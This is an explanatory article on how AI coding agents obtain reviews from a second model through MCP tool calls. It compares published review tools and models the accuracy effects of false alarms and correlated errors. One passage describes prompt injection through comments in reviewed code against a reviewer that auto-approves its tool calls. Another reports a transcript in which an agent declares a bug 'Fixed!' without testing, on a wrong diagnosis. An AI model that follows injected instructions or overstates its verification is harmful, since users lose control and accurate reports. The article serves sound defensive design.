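# When one language model reviews another's work through a tool call

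## How an agent gets a review from another model

People use large language models, which are programs that read text and write a continuation of it, to produce software, reports and analyses. The output can contain errors that look as polished as the rest. One way to catch them is cross-model review, in which a different model reads the work and lists its faults. The model doing the work can send a draft to the second model through a software tool, receive a written review and edit the draft, all without a person relaying messages.

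In self-review, a model rereads its work in the same conversation in which it wrote it. Fresh-context review uses the same model in a new session that contains only the work. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested this arrangement. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song expected it to help because the old conversation would bias the model towards defending what it wrote. In a debate, two or more models answer each other's arguments over several rounds, and a judge or a vote decides the outcome.

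### Context, tools and servers

A model can draw only on its training and its context window, which is all the text it can refer to as it writes. The window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory, holds the instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and everything that tools have returned. In the newest Claude models it has room for a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier turns stay in the window as the conversation grows, so a review that enters at the fifth step is still there at the fiftieth, even if it is wrong, unless the application clears or summarises it.

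A model cannot run anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the application gives the model a list of operations and the inputs each one takes. To use an operation, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. The application runs the operation, adds the output to the conversation as a tool result, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls. An agent is a model running in such a loop. The primary agent does the task, requests the review and decides what to change. The reviewer model, which the primary agent calls through the tool, writes the review.

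The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets developers write the program behind a tool once and have it serve many applications. The current version is dated 2026-07-28, the day Model Context Protocol (2026) announced it. In November 2026 the project set 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides responsibilities among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. It holds the conversation and communicates with the primary agent's model. Each client runs inside the host and communicates with exactly one server. A server is a separate program that offers tools and runs either on the user's machine or on the internet. A review server usually forwards the work to a reviewer model that runs outside the server, then returns the answer.

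Older versions of the protocol also let a server request text from the host's model through a feature called Sampling. The July 2026 version deprecates Sampling, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends that servers call model providers directly. Direct calls suit cross-model review anyway, since the host's model is normally the one whose work needs checking.

### One function, message by message

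Suppose a user asks for a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The primary agent writes this:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops just before n, so `sum_to(3)` adds 1 and 2 and returns 3, where the user wanted 6. The loop runs one time too few, which programmers call an off-by-one error.

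The host has already fetched the server's list of tools and shown it to the agent. One entry is `review_code`, with a sentence on what the tool does and a description of its inputs. The agent decides to use it, and the client sends the server this message (without the version and client details that every real request must carry):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
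  "params": {
    "name": "review_code",
    "arguments": {
      "code": "def sum_to(n):\n    total = 0\n    for i in range(1, n): ...",
      "context": "Should return 1 + 2 + ... + n."
    }
  }
}
```

The server builds a prompt around the code. It can be very short: the one on Glama's *Review MCP Server*, a directory page for a published tool, casts the reviewer as a senior software engineer and asks for a review with no changes. The server sends the prompt to the reviewer model, which answers in ordinary prose, and the server returns that prose in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down:

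```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Two problems. The loop stops at n - 1, so it never adds n; use range(1, n + 1). The total will also overflow for large n, so reject any n above 65535."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

This is verbatim relay, meaning that the server returns the reviewer model's prose without checking, restructuring or labelling it. The text contains two findings, or claimed defects. The first is correct, but the second is false because Python's integers can grow as large as the machine's memory allows. The second is still plausible because it would be true of the signed 32-bit integers that many C programs use, for which 65535 is the largest n whose sum fits.

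Nothing in the message distinguishes the two findings. The value `"isError": false` means the tool ran without trouble, and it would be the same if both findings were wrong. `"complete"` means only that the server needs no further input.

The host now copies the text into the agent's context and calls the model again. The agent changes the loop to `range(1, n + 1)`, which repairs the function. If it also accepts the second finding, it adds a line that rejects every n above 65535. That line introduces a new defect, because it makes the function fail on inputs it would otherwise handle correctly.

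The agent may then send the new version for a second review. Since July 2026 the protocol has had no sessions, so it doesn't link the second call to the first. If a designer wants the reviewer model to have its first review as context, the server has to return an identifier with that review, and the agent has to send it back with the second call.

### Four choices for the designer

The protocol largely leaves the designer of such a tool to decide what the reviewer sees, what it may do, what form its answer takes and who ends the loop.

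By default, the reviewer sees little. Under MCP's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the context it needs. For a review server, that means the arguments of the call and any files the designer lets it open. Without the `context` line in the example, a function that adds the numbers below n would look correct, and the reviewer would have to guess from the name `sum_to` that the user wanted something else. Sending the agent's full reasoning would remove the guesswork, but it would also expose the reviewer to whatever reasoning produced the mistake.

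A reviewer that can only read code must infer what it would do. A reviewer with permission to run the code can call `sum_to(3)`, get 3, and report that result as an observation. It can also call `sum_to(100000)`, get 4,999,950,000, and drop the overflow claim. Running code takes more time, costs more, and gives a second model access to the user's machine.

Prose is the easiest form in which to return a review, but a tool can also return structured data. An MCP tool can declare an output schema, which describes the fields its answer must contain, and return matching data in a field named `structuredContent`. A review could then be a list of findings, each with a line number, the claim, the evidence for it and a note on whether anyone ran the code. The specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. A schema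 check catches a missing line number, but not a false claim with a correct line number.

In the basic version, the loop stops when the primary agent no longer asks for tools, so the agent that did the work also decides when it has been reviewed enough. A designer can instead fix the number of rounds, require the reviewer's approval, or require the work to pass a set of tests. If approval is required, a reviewer that always finds something to object to will never let the agent finish. MCP's specification also recommends that a human be able to refuse any tool call. This lets a person decide whether the code is sent for review, but it does not provide a check on the review that comes back.

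### Why an opinion can pass for a measurement

Here are two tool results as the primary agent might receive them, in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes. One comes from a program that runs tests, and the other from the reviewer model.

```json
[
  { "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
    "content": "FAILED test_sum_to: expected 6, got 3" },
  { "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_02",
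    "content": "The total will overflow for large n." }
]
```

The test log records something that happened, while the sentence about overflow is another model's incorrect judgement. Both have the same type and fields, as would a database record or a thermometer reading. In Anthropic's format, all of them are sent in a message with the role `user`, which is also the role for what the person types.

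The agent sees the tool's name, description and result, but not the program behind the tool. A name like `review_code` suggests that the result is an opinion. From a description such as "check code for bugs", though, the agent cannot tell whether a compiler or a language model does the checking. MCP's optional annotations on a piece of content cover its audience, its priority and when it last changed, but not how the server produced the text. A designer who wants the agent to know that a model wrote the review has to say so in the tool's description or in the result.

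The manuals also often use weather readings as sample tool results. Anthropic's is "15 degrees", and MCP's is a weather report for New York. In OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the tool returns a reading of 25 degrees and the model writes "The weather in Paris today is 25C." Stating the result as fact is appropriate for a weather service, but doing the same with a review would turn "the reviewer thinks the total may overflow" into "the total overflows", and the agent would base its next edit on that. In the sample exchange on the home page of Ask LLM, a published review tool, the assistant accepts two findings and immediately applies both fixes, though this is an advertisement and not evidence of how agents behave.

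This suggests the hypothesis that a primary agent will tend to take a reviewer model's finding as established fact because it arrives through the channel that normally carries facts. Adopting a claim because of where it came from, without checking it, is called deference. The message format makes deference possible but does not prove that it occurs, since the agent also has the code in its context and may well notice that Python integers do not overflow. Measuring uptake, which is how often agents change their work after a finding, will not settle the question either, because an agent that checks every finding and one that checks none will both fix the loop. They will respond differently to a false finding, so a proper test needs false findings, ideally the same ones delivered with and without a label that marks them as a model's opinion.

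### Scoring a review

Suppose the agent submits the whole file in which `sum_to` sits, and the file contains four real errors. The reviewer model returns five findings:

1. The loop in `sum_to` stops one number early.
2. The code opens a file and never closes it.
3. The total in `sum_to` will overflow.
4. A function fails to check for empty input (another function has already done so).
5. Two threads may write to the same variable at once (the program only ever runs one thread).

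Findings 1 and 2 are real, but findings 3, 4 and 5 are false alarms, where the reviewer objected to correct work. If a reviewer only accepts or rejects work as a whole, it raises a false alarm when it rejects correct work.

Precision is the share of the findings that are real errors, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Recall is the share of the real errors that the review finds, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Low recall leaves errors in the file, and the agent may now be more confident in the file than it should be. Low precision takes up the agent's time if it checks each finding. If it doesn't check them, it changes working code in response to the three false alarms.

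Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This review's F1 is 44%. A cautious reviewer that reported only the off-by-one error would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 40%. F1 doesn't account for the harm a false alarm does, so the cautious reviewer would rank lower even though an agent that acted on all its findings would break nothing by doing so.

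The made-up review is somewhat better than the real ones in Song's experiment. Fresh-context reviews there, of 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors, averaged 4.5 findings each, of which 1.4 were actual errors. Precision was 31.5% and recall was 27.1%.

Such figures also depend on how the experimenter decides whether a finding is real. Song compared each finding with the list of known errors and gave points for a position within five lines of the error, for shared keywords and for the right type of error. Any finding that scored too low counted as a false alarm, so reporting a real error missing from the list lowered a reviewer's precision.

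## What published review tools send and return

Developers make these choices differently, as seven published tools show. All seven work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and five are MCP servers. PAL MCP, formerly Zen MCP, is the most elaborate, and Glama's *CodeReview Workflow tool* reproduces the source code of its review function. The simpler server described in raine's *Consult LLM MCP* has one tool, for asking a stronger model about a problem. Lykhoyda's *Ask LLM* documents a family of servers and a plugin that checks reviews before presenting them. The README, or front-page manual, in Glama's *Claude Concilium* describes a set of servers that put the same question to several models. The fifth, dshills' *Second Opinion*, sends code or recent changes to a model for comment.

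The other two are add-ons to Claude Code. *Second Opinion*, from the security company Trail of Bits, is a skill, a set of written instructions for the agent. It shares only its name with dshills' server. OpenAI released codex-plugin-cc at the end of March 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *codex-plugin-cc*). It gives Claude Code users commands for requesting reviews from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

PAL's source code shows the exact text the server adds to a review. For the other six tools, the evidence is documentation, which describes what a tool should do. The code may add text that a README doesn't mention.

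| Tool | What goes to the reviewer | What the reviewer can open or run | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, `codereview` | The agent's request and findings, and the full text of the files | Nothing, but it can ask for more files | Prose findings by severity, inside a structured response |
| PAL, `clink` | A task and its scope | The whole repository, linters and tests | A report that ends in a summary |
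| consult-llm-mcp | A prompt from the agent, chosen files, recent changes | The codebase, if the reviewer is a command-line program | Prose, sometimes with a conversation ID in front |
| ask-llm | A prompt, which can point to files | Depends on the provider | Prose, plus fields about the call |
| Claude Concilium | A problem statement of under 500 characters | README sets out no permissions | Answers, or an error code |
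| dshills' Second Opinion | Code, a list of changes or a commit | README describes no access | README gives no format |
| Trail of Bits' skill | A list of changes and, by default, the project's instructions | Depends on the program | Fields from Codex, prose from Google's Antigravity |
| codex-plugin-cc | Uncommitted changes, or changes against a chosen base | Read-only review | Output that the user fetches with a command |

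### What the reviewer sees

PAL's `codereview` makes the agent review the code itself before the server contacts the reviewer model. In the first call, the agent lists the files and outlines a plan, and the server replies with a list of things to examine. In the second call, the agent reports what it found. The server then sends the reviewer the agent's findings, its list of issues with their severities and the full text of the files. It prompts the reviewer to look for remaining issues and to judge whether the agent's analysis is complete.

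This saves the reviewer from repeating work, but if the agent has wrongly reported that the loop in `sum_to` is correct, the reviewer will read that report along with the code. The program could make this worse by always entering "high" as the agent's confidence in each finding in the text for the reviewer, so a doubtful finding appears to reach the reviewer as a confident one. A comment in the source code calls this a dummy value needed for compatibility with other code.

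Trail of Bits' skill sends a diff, a listing of the lines that changed. The skill captures the diff once, so two reviewers of the same work get the same input. Its list of inputs does not include the agent's own conclusions. But a diff leaves out the unchanged code around it, so a reviewer that sees only a diff can easily make the fourth error in the invented review above, which was to report a missing check that another function already performed.

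Claude Concilium's instructions call for the agent to describe the problem in under 500 characters. `sum_to` and its one-line specification fit in that space, but most source files do not, so the agent has to choose what to include and may leave out the part it has misunderstood.

### Prose with a note, or a list of fields

PAL's general chat tool, which users can also ask for second opinions, comes close to verbatim relay. According to the source code in Glama's *Chat tool*, the server takes the other model's prose, draws a line under it and adds a note. For the review of `sum_to`, the agent would receive this:

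```text
The loop stops at n - 1, so it never adds n; range(1, n + 1) would
fix this. The total will also overflow for large n, which rejecting
any n above 65535 would prevent.
```

---

AGENT'S TURN: Evaluate this perspective alongside your analysis
to form a comprehensive solution ...
```

The rest of the note directs the agent back to the user's task. The word "perspective" marks the text as an opinion, which relaying the answer alone would not do. But the server adds the same note to every answer. In an exchange recorded on Glama, the model was asked for a number between 1 and 10 and replied "7", and the server still added the same invitation to evaluate this perspective. A note this general can't help the agent tell the correct finding about the loop from the false one about overflow.

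The chat tool gives the agent much stricter instructions when the other model writes code for it to use. The server saves the code to a file and warns that it may contain partial snippets "from another AI with limited context". It tells the agent to adapt the code, run the available tests and delete the file afterwards. The false claim about overflow could also lead the agent to break `sum_to`, but it would come with only the general note.

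Trail of Bits' skill takes the other approach on its Codex path. It runs Codex as a command-line program and supplies a schema that the answer must fit, without an MCP server. The false finding might then look like this (the field names are only for illustration):

```json
{
  "severity": 2,
  "file": "sums.py",
  "line": 4,
  "issue": "The total overflows for large n.",
  "correction": "Reject any n above 65535."
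}
```

Separate findings are easier to handle than a paragraph. The agent can check them one at a time, and a program can sort them, confirm that a cited line exists or reject an answer that isn't valid JSON. The skill has the agent present each finding with its severity, location, impact, suggested correction and the name of the model that produced it.

The false overflow claim may look more credible, though, with a line number and a severity of 2, which means "medium" in this schema. Severity describes how much harm a defect would do if it were real, but a reader could easily mistake it for how likely the defect is. A reviewer writing prose might also say that the total "may overflow in some languages", which would give an agent a reason to check which language the code is in. A schema would lose that doubt unless it had a field for confidence or evidence, or the reviewer put the doubt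 in the description. Only experiments can show whether agents check fields more carefully than prose.

A tool can return structured output without structuring the review itself. Ask-llm's output schema has fields for the provider, the response, the model, a session ID and the usage, and the review is prose inside the `response` field. PAL's `codereview` is similar. According to a description in the code on Glama, PAL's workflow tools return a structured response that combines the agent's investigation with the reviewer's analysis. But the reviewer's prompt, also on Glama, specifies written findings followed by a summary, the top three fixes and some positive aspects. Always requesting three fixes could encourage a reviewer to come up with three even when the code has only one real fault.

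MCP also allows annotations on the tool itself, which are hints about what it does. PAL's chat tool sets `readOnlyHint` to false because it can write files. The protocol's November 2025 version requires clients to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since any server can label its tools harmless. A review from a trusted server can still contain false findings.

### Instructions for the agent's next step

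After a second model's review, PAL's `codereview` returns the most explicit warning, that the agent must "critically evaluate and validate the expert findings rather than accepting them blindly". It also includes a request to separate the findings the agent has confirmed from those it has only taken from the reviewer. If the agent did this for `sum_to`, it would test the overflow claim and drop it.

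Other wording in PAL pushes the agent towards action. A second completion message, apparently for reviews that no other model has checked, congratulates the agent on finding all significant issues and tells it to start on the most important fixes immediately. If the reviewer needs more files, its prompt tells it to reply with a field called `mandatory_instructions`, so the agent receives the request as a command.

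The Trail of Bits skill produces findings but does not apply them, leaving decisions about fixes to the user. The agent has to keep the reviewer's findings separate from its own assessment. In Claude Concilium's final steps, the agent compares the answers, looks for consensus and applies the combined solution. Its README recommends manual verification for security reviews but not for ordinary code reviews. The review commands in ask-llm's plugin check each finding against the source code, while its `/compare` command shows the raw answers side by side without this check.

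Developers also disagree about what it means when two reviewers agree. Raine's README has an example in which Gemini and Codex recommend the same solution, and describes their agreement as "providing confidence in the approach". Trail of Bits asks the agent to summarise agreements "without turning agreement into proof". The second position is safer because two models can make the same mistake, particularly if the agent has sent both the same misleading description.

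Instructions like these show what a designer wanted, but not whether agents comply. The transcripts in raine's README, presented there as real-world examples, give some evidence of how agents behave. In one, a plugin for the text editor Neovim stops with the error "attempt to call method 'child' (a nil value)". Nil is the Lua programming language's term for the absence of a value. The agent consults Gemini, which answers that a Neovim function can return nil where the plugin expects a node (a piece of the parsed program) and recommends a different function. The agent replies "Perfect!", repeats the explanation and makes the change.

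The explanation doesn't fit the code in the transcript, because the failing line runs only after a check that the node is not nil. The error also means that the object exists but has no method called `child`. Lua gives a different error when the object itself is missing. The function had probably begun to return lists of nodes, as it does in newer versions of Neovim. The replacement function returns single nodes, so the fix may well have worked even though the diagnosis was wrong. The transcript shows no test before the agent announces "Fixed!", and in its closing summary the agent still gives avoiding nil nodes as a reason for the change.

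In another of raine's examples, Codex recommends a caching strategy, the agent objects that payments need stronger guarantees, and Codex revises its advice. A developer chose both examples to advertise a tool, so they show that agents can accept a doubtful explanation or challenge advice, but not how often they do either.

### Permissions and exposure

The tools differ in how much they let the reviewer do on the user's machine. PAL's `clink` tool starts another coding agent as the reviewer. The prompt on Glama gives that agent "full repository access" and lets it run tests and linters, which are programs that look for common mistakes.

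An earlier version of the Trail of Bits skill ran Codex in a read-only sandbox, where it could read files but not change them. It ran Google's Gemini program with the `--yolo` option, which approves every tool call without asking anyone. According to a safety note in the document, Gemini would carry out any action its extensions requested. The document also said the two programs could run at once because both commands were read-only. The task was read-only, but nothing enforced that limit on Gemini.

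Automatic approval is especially risky in code review because the reviewer reads text that other people may have written. A comment in a submitted file could contain instructions to the model (prompt injection), and a reviewer running with `--yolo` could follow them before a person noticed. The current version of the skill forbids the agent from turning on automatic approval of writes to get a review to run. It also keeps the user's requirements separate from repository content in the prompt. Consult-llm-mcp runs Cursor, another coding agent, in a mode that blocks shell commands by default, but users can allow specific ones, such as the command that displays recent changes.

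Cross-model review usually sends code to a second company. Someone who uses Claude Code already sends code to Anthropic, and a review by Codex sends some of it to OpenAI as well. The arguments that a person reads before approving the tool call may not show how much code is sent. With consult-llm-mcp, for example, a command-line reviewer can explore the codebase itself, so it may send files that the agent never listed.

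An error can also change where the code goes. If the OpenAI or Gemini quota runs out, Claude Concilium falls back to Qwen and then DeepSeek, both from Chinese companies. The user may have agreed only to a review by OpenAI. Trail of Bits tells the agent not to cycle through providers after quota or authentication failures.

Ask-llm and dshills' server can both use Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer, so the code never leaves it. Reviews from local models may be somewhat lower in quality. Ask-llm's default local model, with 7 billion parameters, is far smaller than the leading commercial models. Consult-llm-mcp also has a web mode that copies the prompt to the clipboard, so the user can read it before pasting it into a chatbot.

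### Failed calls, cost and delay

A reviewer that found no defects and one that couldn't open the code can both return an empty list of findings. To avoid confusing the two, Trail of Bits' skill counts a review as incomplete if the program exits with an error, returns nothing, returns invalid JSON, or couldn't inspect the code because a permission was denied. The agent has to report the failure along with any partial results. Claude Concilium's servers return error codes such as `QUOTA_EXCEEDED`, which an agent is unlikely to mistake for approval.

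Partial failures are harder to notice. Dshills' server truncates large commits (saved sets of changes), and its README does not mention any warning to the agent. The agent could then mistake a review of the first half of a commit for a review of all of it. Trail of Bits forbids silent truncation and has the agent ask for a narrower scope. Ask-llm switches to a lighter model when the usual one fails, for instance from GPT-5.4 to its "mini" version. The call succeeds and the review looks normal, so the `model` field may be the agent's only sign that a weaker model wrote it.

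Dshills' server limits each model call to 30 seconds, while Trail of Bits allows ten minutes per review. A short limit keeps the agent from waiting long but can cut off a model that reasons at length before answering. Asking two reviewers at once adds little delay, although the user pays for both or draws on two usage allowances.

Long reviews also take up space in the agent's context. One answer in raine's transcripts runs to more than 600 lines. With PAL's `clink`, the reviewer reads the files in its own context and returns only a final report, according to the copy of the tool's README at Claude Marketplaces. The report ends with a summary of at most 500 words.

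Usage is hardest to predict when the review starts automatically. According to Vaughan, the ordinary review command in codex-plugin-cc runs when the user asks for it, optionally in the background. The plugin also has an experimental review gate that can block Claude Code. Aident's *How to Use Codex Inside Claude Code for Code Review* recommends starting with manual reviews and cites OpenAI's warning that an unattended gate can set off a long loop between Claude and Codex and quickly use up the user's limits.

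## When a review raises or lowers the quality of the result

A review improves the work only if it leads the primary agent to change something, but any change can also introduce an error. Accuracy after a review therefore depends on how well the reviewer judges the draft and how the agent responds. Simple arithmetic separates these two factors and shows how a useless reviewer can appear to help.

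### Repairs minus breakages

Suppose an agent writes a large number of drafts, each either correct or wrong. The reviewer accepts or rejects each one, and any review that asks for a change counts as a rejection. The agent leaves accepted drafts alone and revises rejected ones once. Five numbers then determine the result:

- p is the share of drafts that are correct before the review.
- r is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects.
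- f is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer rejects, which makes it the false-alarm rate.
- s is the chance that the agent repairs a wrong draft after a rejection.
- d is the chance that the agent breaks a correct draft after a rejection.

To count the repairs, start with the wrong drafts (1 − p), keep the ones the reviewer rejects (r), and of those keep the ones the agent puts right (s). To count the breakages, start with the correct drafts (p), keep the ones the reviewer rejects (f), and of those keep the ones the agent spoils (d). The review changes accuracy by the difference:

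```text
change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r × s  −  p × f × d
```

Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent writes 1,000 drafts, of which 800 are correct (p = 0.8). The reviewer might as well toss a coin, since it rejects half of the wrong drafts and half of the correct ones (r = f = 0.5). That sends back 100 wrong drafts and 400 correct ones. The agent repairs 40% of the wrong drafts it gets back (s = 0.4), which makes 40 repairs. The rest depends on d:

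| d | Repaired | Broken | Correct at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40 | 8 | 832 | +3.2 points |
| 0.1 | 40 | 40 | 800 | none |
| 0.2 | 40 | 80 | 760 | −4 points |

The reviewer is no better than chance in all three rows, so its rejections don't indicate which drafts are wrong. The gain in the top row comes entirely from the agent taking a second look and mostly leaving correct drafts alone when the reviewer rejects them. The same reviewer can harm an agent that defers to it, because that agent changes correct drafts in response to false alarms.

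A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer is good. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a case in which one model both wrote and reviewed answers to olympiad mathematics problems. As reviewer, the model rejected 18 correct answers. It then left 15 of them unchanged and made the other three wrong.

A lower false-alarm rate protects even an agent that trusts the reviewer too much. If the reviewer in the example rejected only 5% of correct drafts, it would send back 40 of them. Even if the agent ruined all 40, it would end up with as many correct drafts as it had before the review.

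Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses a shorter form of the same formula. The correction rate (r × s) is the share of wrong drafts that end up right, and the corruption rate (f × d) is the share of correct drafts that end up wrong. Review raises accuracy only if the correction rate exceeds the corruption rate multiplied by p/(1 − p). That multiplier is 3 when 75% of drafts start out correct and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a review that corrupts more than about one in 19 correct drafts lowers accuracy even if every error is repaired. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points to the same effect in reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. If a team upgrades its agent but keeps the same review tool, reviews that used to raise accuracy could start to lower it, unless the new agent is also better at resisting false alarms.

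A repair rate of 40% isn't especially pessimistic. In all 14 settings that *Detection Without Correction* (2026) covers, a model that had detected an error was more likely to produce another wrong answer than a correct one. It is also hard to raise s without raising d. In *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues had a small Llama 3 model reconsider its own answers to three sets of questions. Prompting it to look for errors, rather than simply asking again, raised the share of wrong answers it fixed from 29% to 49% but cut the share of correct answers it kept from 91% to 68%.

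### How false alarms add up

Some loops send the work back until the reviewer has no more objections, so a correct draft risks a false alarm at each review. If the reviews are independent and each has a probability f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in k reviews is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f = 0.1 and five reviews, that is 41%. If the reviewer makes the same judgement every time, the chance stays at 10%. Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere in between.

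Repetition catches more real errors too. If each review rejects half of the wrong drafts, five independent reviews will reject 97% of them at least once. Requiring several reviews to agree reduces false rejections but lets more errors through. If three of the five had to agree, they would reject 50% of wrong drafts and fewer than 1% of correct ones. If all five had to agree, they would reject only 3% of wrong drafts. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares these three rules using nine samples per round from a model checking its own answers. The stricter rules preserved more correct answers but missed more errors, and under every rule the model broke more answers than it fixed.

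When the agent revises after each round, the effects compound. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives that, if the rates never change, accuracy settles at the correction rate divided by the sum of the correction and corruption rates. With d = 0.2, the accuracy of the agent in the example falls from 80% to 76%, then to 73%, and eventually to 67%, while with d = 0.02 it climbs towards 95%. Real rates probably do change, since the agent tends to fix the easy errors first and has fewer repairs to make in later rounds.

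### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose two reviewers have recalls of r₁ and r₂. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that at least one of them finds is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), so two reviewers with 50% recall find 75% between them. If they find and miss exactly the same errors, they still find only 50%. False alarms combine in the same way. Two independent reviewers that each reject 10% of correct drafts will reject 19% between them.

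In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether such mistakes are independent. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

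The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. Two programs from different universities failed 2,297 and 936 times, and they failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent.

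Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

The combined-recall formula overestimates recall when some errors are harder for both reviewers to find than others, even if neither reviewer influences the other. In another invented example, half of the errors are easy, so that any reviewer finds 90% of them, and half are hard, so that any reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer has a recall of 50%. Together, two reviewers find 99% of the easy errors and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall, instead of the 75% given by the formula.

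Knight and Leveson found that their students' programs did not fail independently, which critics blamed on the way the students had developed them. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with other programs. They also stressed that they had claimed only that independence failed for their programs and that predictions based on it may be too optimistic. Many of the coinciding failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated. Two reviewers could likewise have different weaknesses and still overlook the same error.

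Programs written by language models show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But a single bad program, which any vote can easily overrule, accounted for more than half of the original average. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

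Using different models recovers part of the missing independence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared votes among five programs. Groups of programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Mixing strong models may help less than hoped, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers.

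Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, as Trail of Bits warns users of its skill. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%.

These experiments all concern mistakes in producing answers, and a model reviewing another's work might still notice an error it would have made itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested reviewing directly and found that the more a checking model's own solutions resembled those of the model it checked, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers.

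### Six reasons a second model might help

Different errors are only one possible reason for a gain. The others call for different designs, and some of them need no second model at all. Each has a comparison that would help to isolate it:

| Possible reason | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Checking is easier than producing | In new sessions with equal budgets, the same model either reviews and revises the draft or starts again from scratch |
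| The context is fresh | The same model reviews the same material, in the old conversation or in a new one |
| The second model makes different errors | With two equally strong models, one review from each against two from the same one |
| The second model is stronger | The reviewer model does the whole task alone |
| The loop spends more computation | The primary agent gets the same extra budget for retries or self-review |
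| The reviewer brings new information | The primary agent gets the same files or test results without a reviewer |

Experiments seldom change only one thing at a time. In *Cross-Context Review*, the fresh reviewer lost both the earlier conversation and the user's request, so the effect of starting fresh can't be separated from the effect of having less information. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) treats these as separate choices, because a reviewer in a new session can still be given the earlier conversation. Across 47 software designs, each with three planted omissions, a fresh reviewer that received the scripted design conversation found about one more omission per document than one without it. On defects visible in the document itself, fresh reviewers did about equally well with or without the conversation.

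When review by a second model improves the result, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the second model is stronger. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that one review from each of two models caught significantly more planted errors than two reviews from the model that wrote the work. It did not find that they caught significantly more than two reviews from the strongest outside model, so the advantage could have come from that model's strength. The study also matched the number of review calls, but those calls may have used different amounts of computation.

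Swapping the roles of the two models can help show whether a benefit comes from their differences, because such a benefit should appear in both directions. Reitich gave each model the other's worked solutions, rather than reviews, on 500 arithmetic problems. Working alone, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% and Mistral solved 34.6%. Mistral rose to 85.2% when it saw Llama's solutions, while Llama fell to 67.4% when it saw Mistral's. Mistral's improved score was only 1.4 points above Llama's score alone, so someone with access to both models could have got nearly all of the benefit by giving Llama the task.

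New information can make a harmful review loop useful even when the critic is no better. Reitich reanalyses results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 for GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems. The model's score fell from 191 correct to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. When the procedure used the answer key to leave correct answers alone, which reduced the false-alarm rate to zero, the score instead rose to 195. A reviewer that runs `sum_to(3)` and reports a 3 also supplies new information, but the primary agent could have run the function itself and avoided the cost of a second model.

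### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every draft as either correct or wrong. Suppose the agent fixes the loop in `sum_to` and also adds the needless limit of 65535. The function was wrong before and is still wrong for large n, so the formula shows no change, even though the function now works for most numbers anyone is likely to try. This limitation is serious for long reports and large programs because they nearly always contain some error.

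A single rejection rate also doesn't show why the reviewer objected. A review that rejected the original `sum_to` only because of the imaginary overflow would count towards r but wouldn't help the agent find the real fault. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities.

The five numbers are specific to a particular agent, reviewer, prompt and set of tasks. Reitich found that predictions from pooled rates could be wrong when the mix of easy and hard problems changed, so a team can't safely use rates measured on small bug fixes to predict results for a redesign.

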